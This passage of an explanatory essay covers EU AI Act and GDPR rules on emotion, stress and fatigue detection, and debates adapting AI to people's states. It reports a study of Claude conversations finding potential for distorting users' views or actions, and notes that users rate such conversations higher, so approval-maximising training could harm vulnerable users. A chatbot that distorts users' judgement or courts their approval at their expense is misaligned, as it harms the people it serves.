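Stress is harder to classify because it is both a physical response and a feeling. The European Commission does not accept general monitoring of stress at work as a health or safety measure, and it considers workplace systems that detect burnout or depression to be banned. An employer may not use measured stress levels to infer anxiety unless stress creates a specific danger, such as when someone operates dangerous machinery. Even then, the employer may not use the data to judge the person's performance.

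The two exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers treatment only if it uses certified medical devices, and the safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. Employers must also consider whether a less intrusive method would work.

Trust detectors may also fall under the ban. The Commission interprets "emotion" broadly and warns against avoiding the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. An employer who used Akash and colleagues' sensor, which estimated trust from brain activity and sweat, could therefore break the law, especially as the sensor may have been detecting frustration. Estimating trust from whether staff accepted the last few recommendations would probably be legal, because it requires no biometric data.

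### Is a tired person vulnerable?

The Act also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities that come from a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

A vulnerability can be temporary. The European Commission says temporary unemployment and heavy debt may count as vulnerabilities, but loneliness does not, because anyone can experience it and it is not a social or economic situation. The same reasoning seems to exclude stress and tiredness.

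Suppose a lender's app offers ruinous loans to people when it estimates that they are exhausted. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities could apply if the app targets people who are already deep in debt, but probably not if it targets tired people with ordinary finances. A separate ban might apply in the second case, but only if the app uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and the harm is significant. Selling extended warranties to tired customers would probably fall outside both bans, because each customer loses little.

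### Which duties apply in December 2026

Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August that year. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. A year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

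Under the EU's AI Act, emotion recognition outside work and education is legal but high-risk. Most of the Act's rules have applied since 2 August 2026, including the duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is used on them. The stricter requirements for such high-risk systems do not apply until 2 December 2027. Lawmakers postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Act* also lists tools for managing workers as high-risk, so a fatigue detector could be high-risk if an employer used it to manage staff.

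Data-protection law applies whether or not the AI Act does. An estimate that a named doctor is tired is personal data, so under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) the hospital needs a legal basis for making it and a specific purpose for using it. Health data has extra protection, which is likely to cover recordings of heart or brain activity if they reveal something about a person's health, but may not cover a video of facial expressions. Biometric data has the same extra protection only when an organisation uses it to identify someone. If a camera infers frustration without identifying anyone, its data can therefore count as biometric under the AI Act without getting the GDPR's extra protection for biometric data.

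Consent is a weak safeguard at work because employees may agree to be monitored by a camera out of worry about what their manager will think if they refuse. A customer can refuse more easily by closing the app, but only if the company has made clear that it estimates their state and why.

### Distressed and dependent chatbot users

Chatbots can often recognise distress from what users write, and the emotion ban does not cover this, so developers' own rules matter a good deal. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it, but should also show that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Dependence is acceptable under the constitution if the person would endorse it on reflection, and Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses to influence people. OpenAI's Model Spec,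 as revised in October 2025, discourages responses that could contribute to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

These documents describe what developers intend. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens in practice, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. It looked for the risk of *disempowerment*, meaning that a conversation could distort someone's view of reality, or lead them to make value judgements that were not really their own or to act against their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were much more common when people discussed personal matters such as relationships.

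The researchers also identified circumstances that made disempowerment more likely. The Decoder reports that the most common was user vulnerability, which appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. That would be about 5,000 in the sample. Emotional attachment to Claude appeared in 1 in 1,200 conversations, dependency in 1 in 2,500, and treating Claude as an authority figure in 1 in 3,900.

Most conversations with vulnerable users did not show the more serious problems. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports distorted views of reality in 1 in 1,300 conversations and distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Even if every conversation with a distorted view of reality involved a vulnerable user, these would make up only about 23% of conversations with vulnerable users. The study measured the potential for harm from what people wrote, so it cannot show how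 many were later harmed.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear. Claude's users may have changed, or people may have become more willing to discuss sensitive subjects with it.

Sharma and colleagues also found that users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with greater potential for disempowerment. A developer who trains a chatbot to maximise approval could therefore make it worse for vulnerable users without intending to.

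### Arguments for and against adaptation

Safety is the strongest reason to adapt to someone's state. A tired driver endangers passengers and other road users, who have no say in whether he takes a break. This helps justify the EU's requirement for drowsiness warnings. Patients have a similar interest in whether their doctor is fit to read an X-ray.

One reply is that an organisation can often provide the same protection without estimating anyone's state. A hospital could limit shifts to ten hours, or have a second doctor check every difficult X-ray read after midnight. Such rules apply to everyone and need no cameras. But they make colleagues spend time checking the work of doctors who are wide awake, and they miss the doctor who arrives at noon after a sleepless night.

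Adaptation could also reduce errors, but there is little evidence so far that detecting people's states helps to do this. In the earlier calculation for doctors like Leila, acting on a fatigue detector helped only when fatigue was common. Detectors may improve, but an organisation that wants to monitor its staff should still show that its detector does better than a simple rule based on the time of day.

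One objection to monitoring is privacy, since a camera installed to detect fatigue also records who talks to whom and who looks unhappy. The European Commission also warns that continuous monitoring with wearable devices may increase stress at work, which is one of the problems monitoring is meant to reduce.

Designers can answer part of this objection by processing the video on the workstation, deleting it at once and showing the estimate only to the doctor. The Commission takes a similar approach to training. A call centre may use emotion recognition to help employees practise, provided the results are never shown to managers responsible for staff and do not affect the employees' jobs. Employees still have to trust their employer to keep to these limits.

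A second objection is that adaptation can be paternalistic. Leila is an adult and a qualified doctor, and a program that hides advice or takes cases away from her overrides her judgement, sometimes because of a false alarm. She could instead set the rules herself while rested. For example, she might ask the system to make her record her own answer before seeing its advice whenever she works past midnight, and she could turn this off. This respects her choice, but the people who most need such a rule may never ask for it.

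Adaptation may also treat people unequally. Suppose a camera wrongly flags most rested doctors as tired on 20% of shifts, but flags a doctor with naturally drooping eyelids on 40%. If each false alarm sent some of a flagged doctor's cases to the AI, the doctor with drooping eyelids would lose more work and practice than her colleagues.

Developers can test for this by comparing error rates across groups, but they may need sensitive data about disability or ethnicity. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act extended the legal basis for using such data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Giving everyone the same system is not necessarily fairer, because a design tested only on rested day workers may work badly for night workers.
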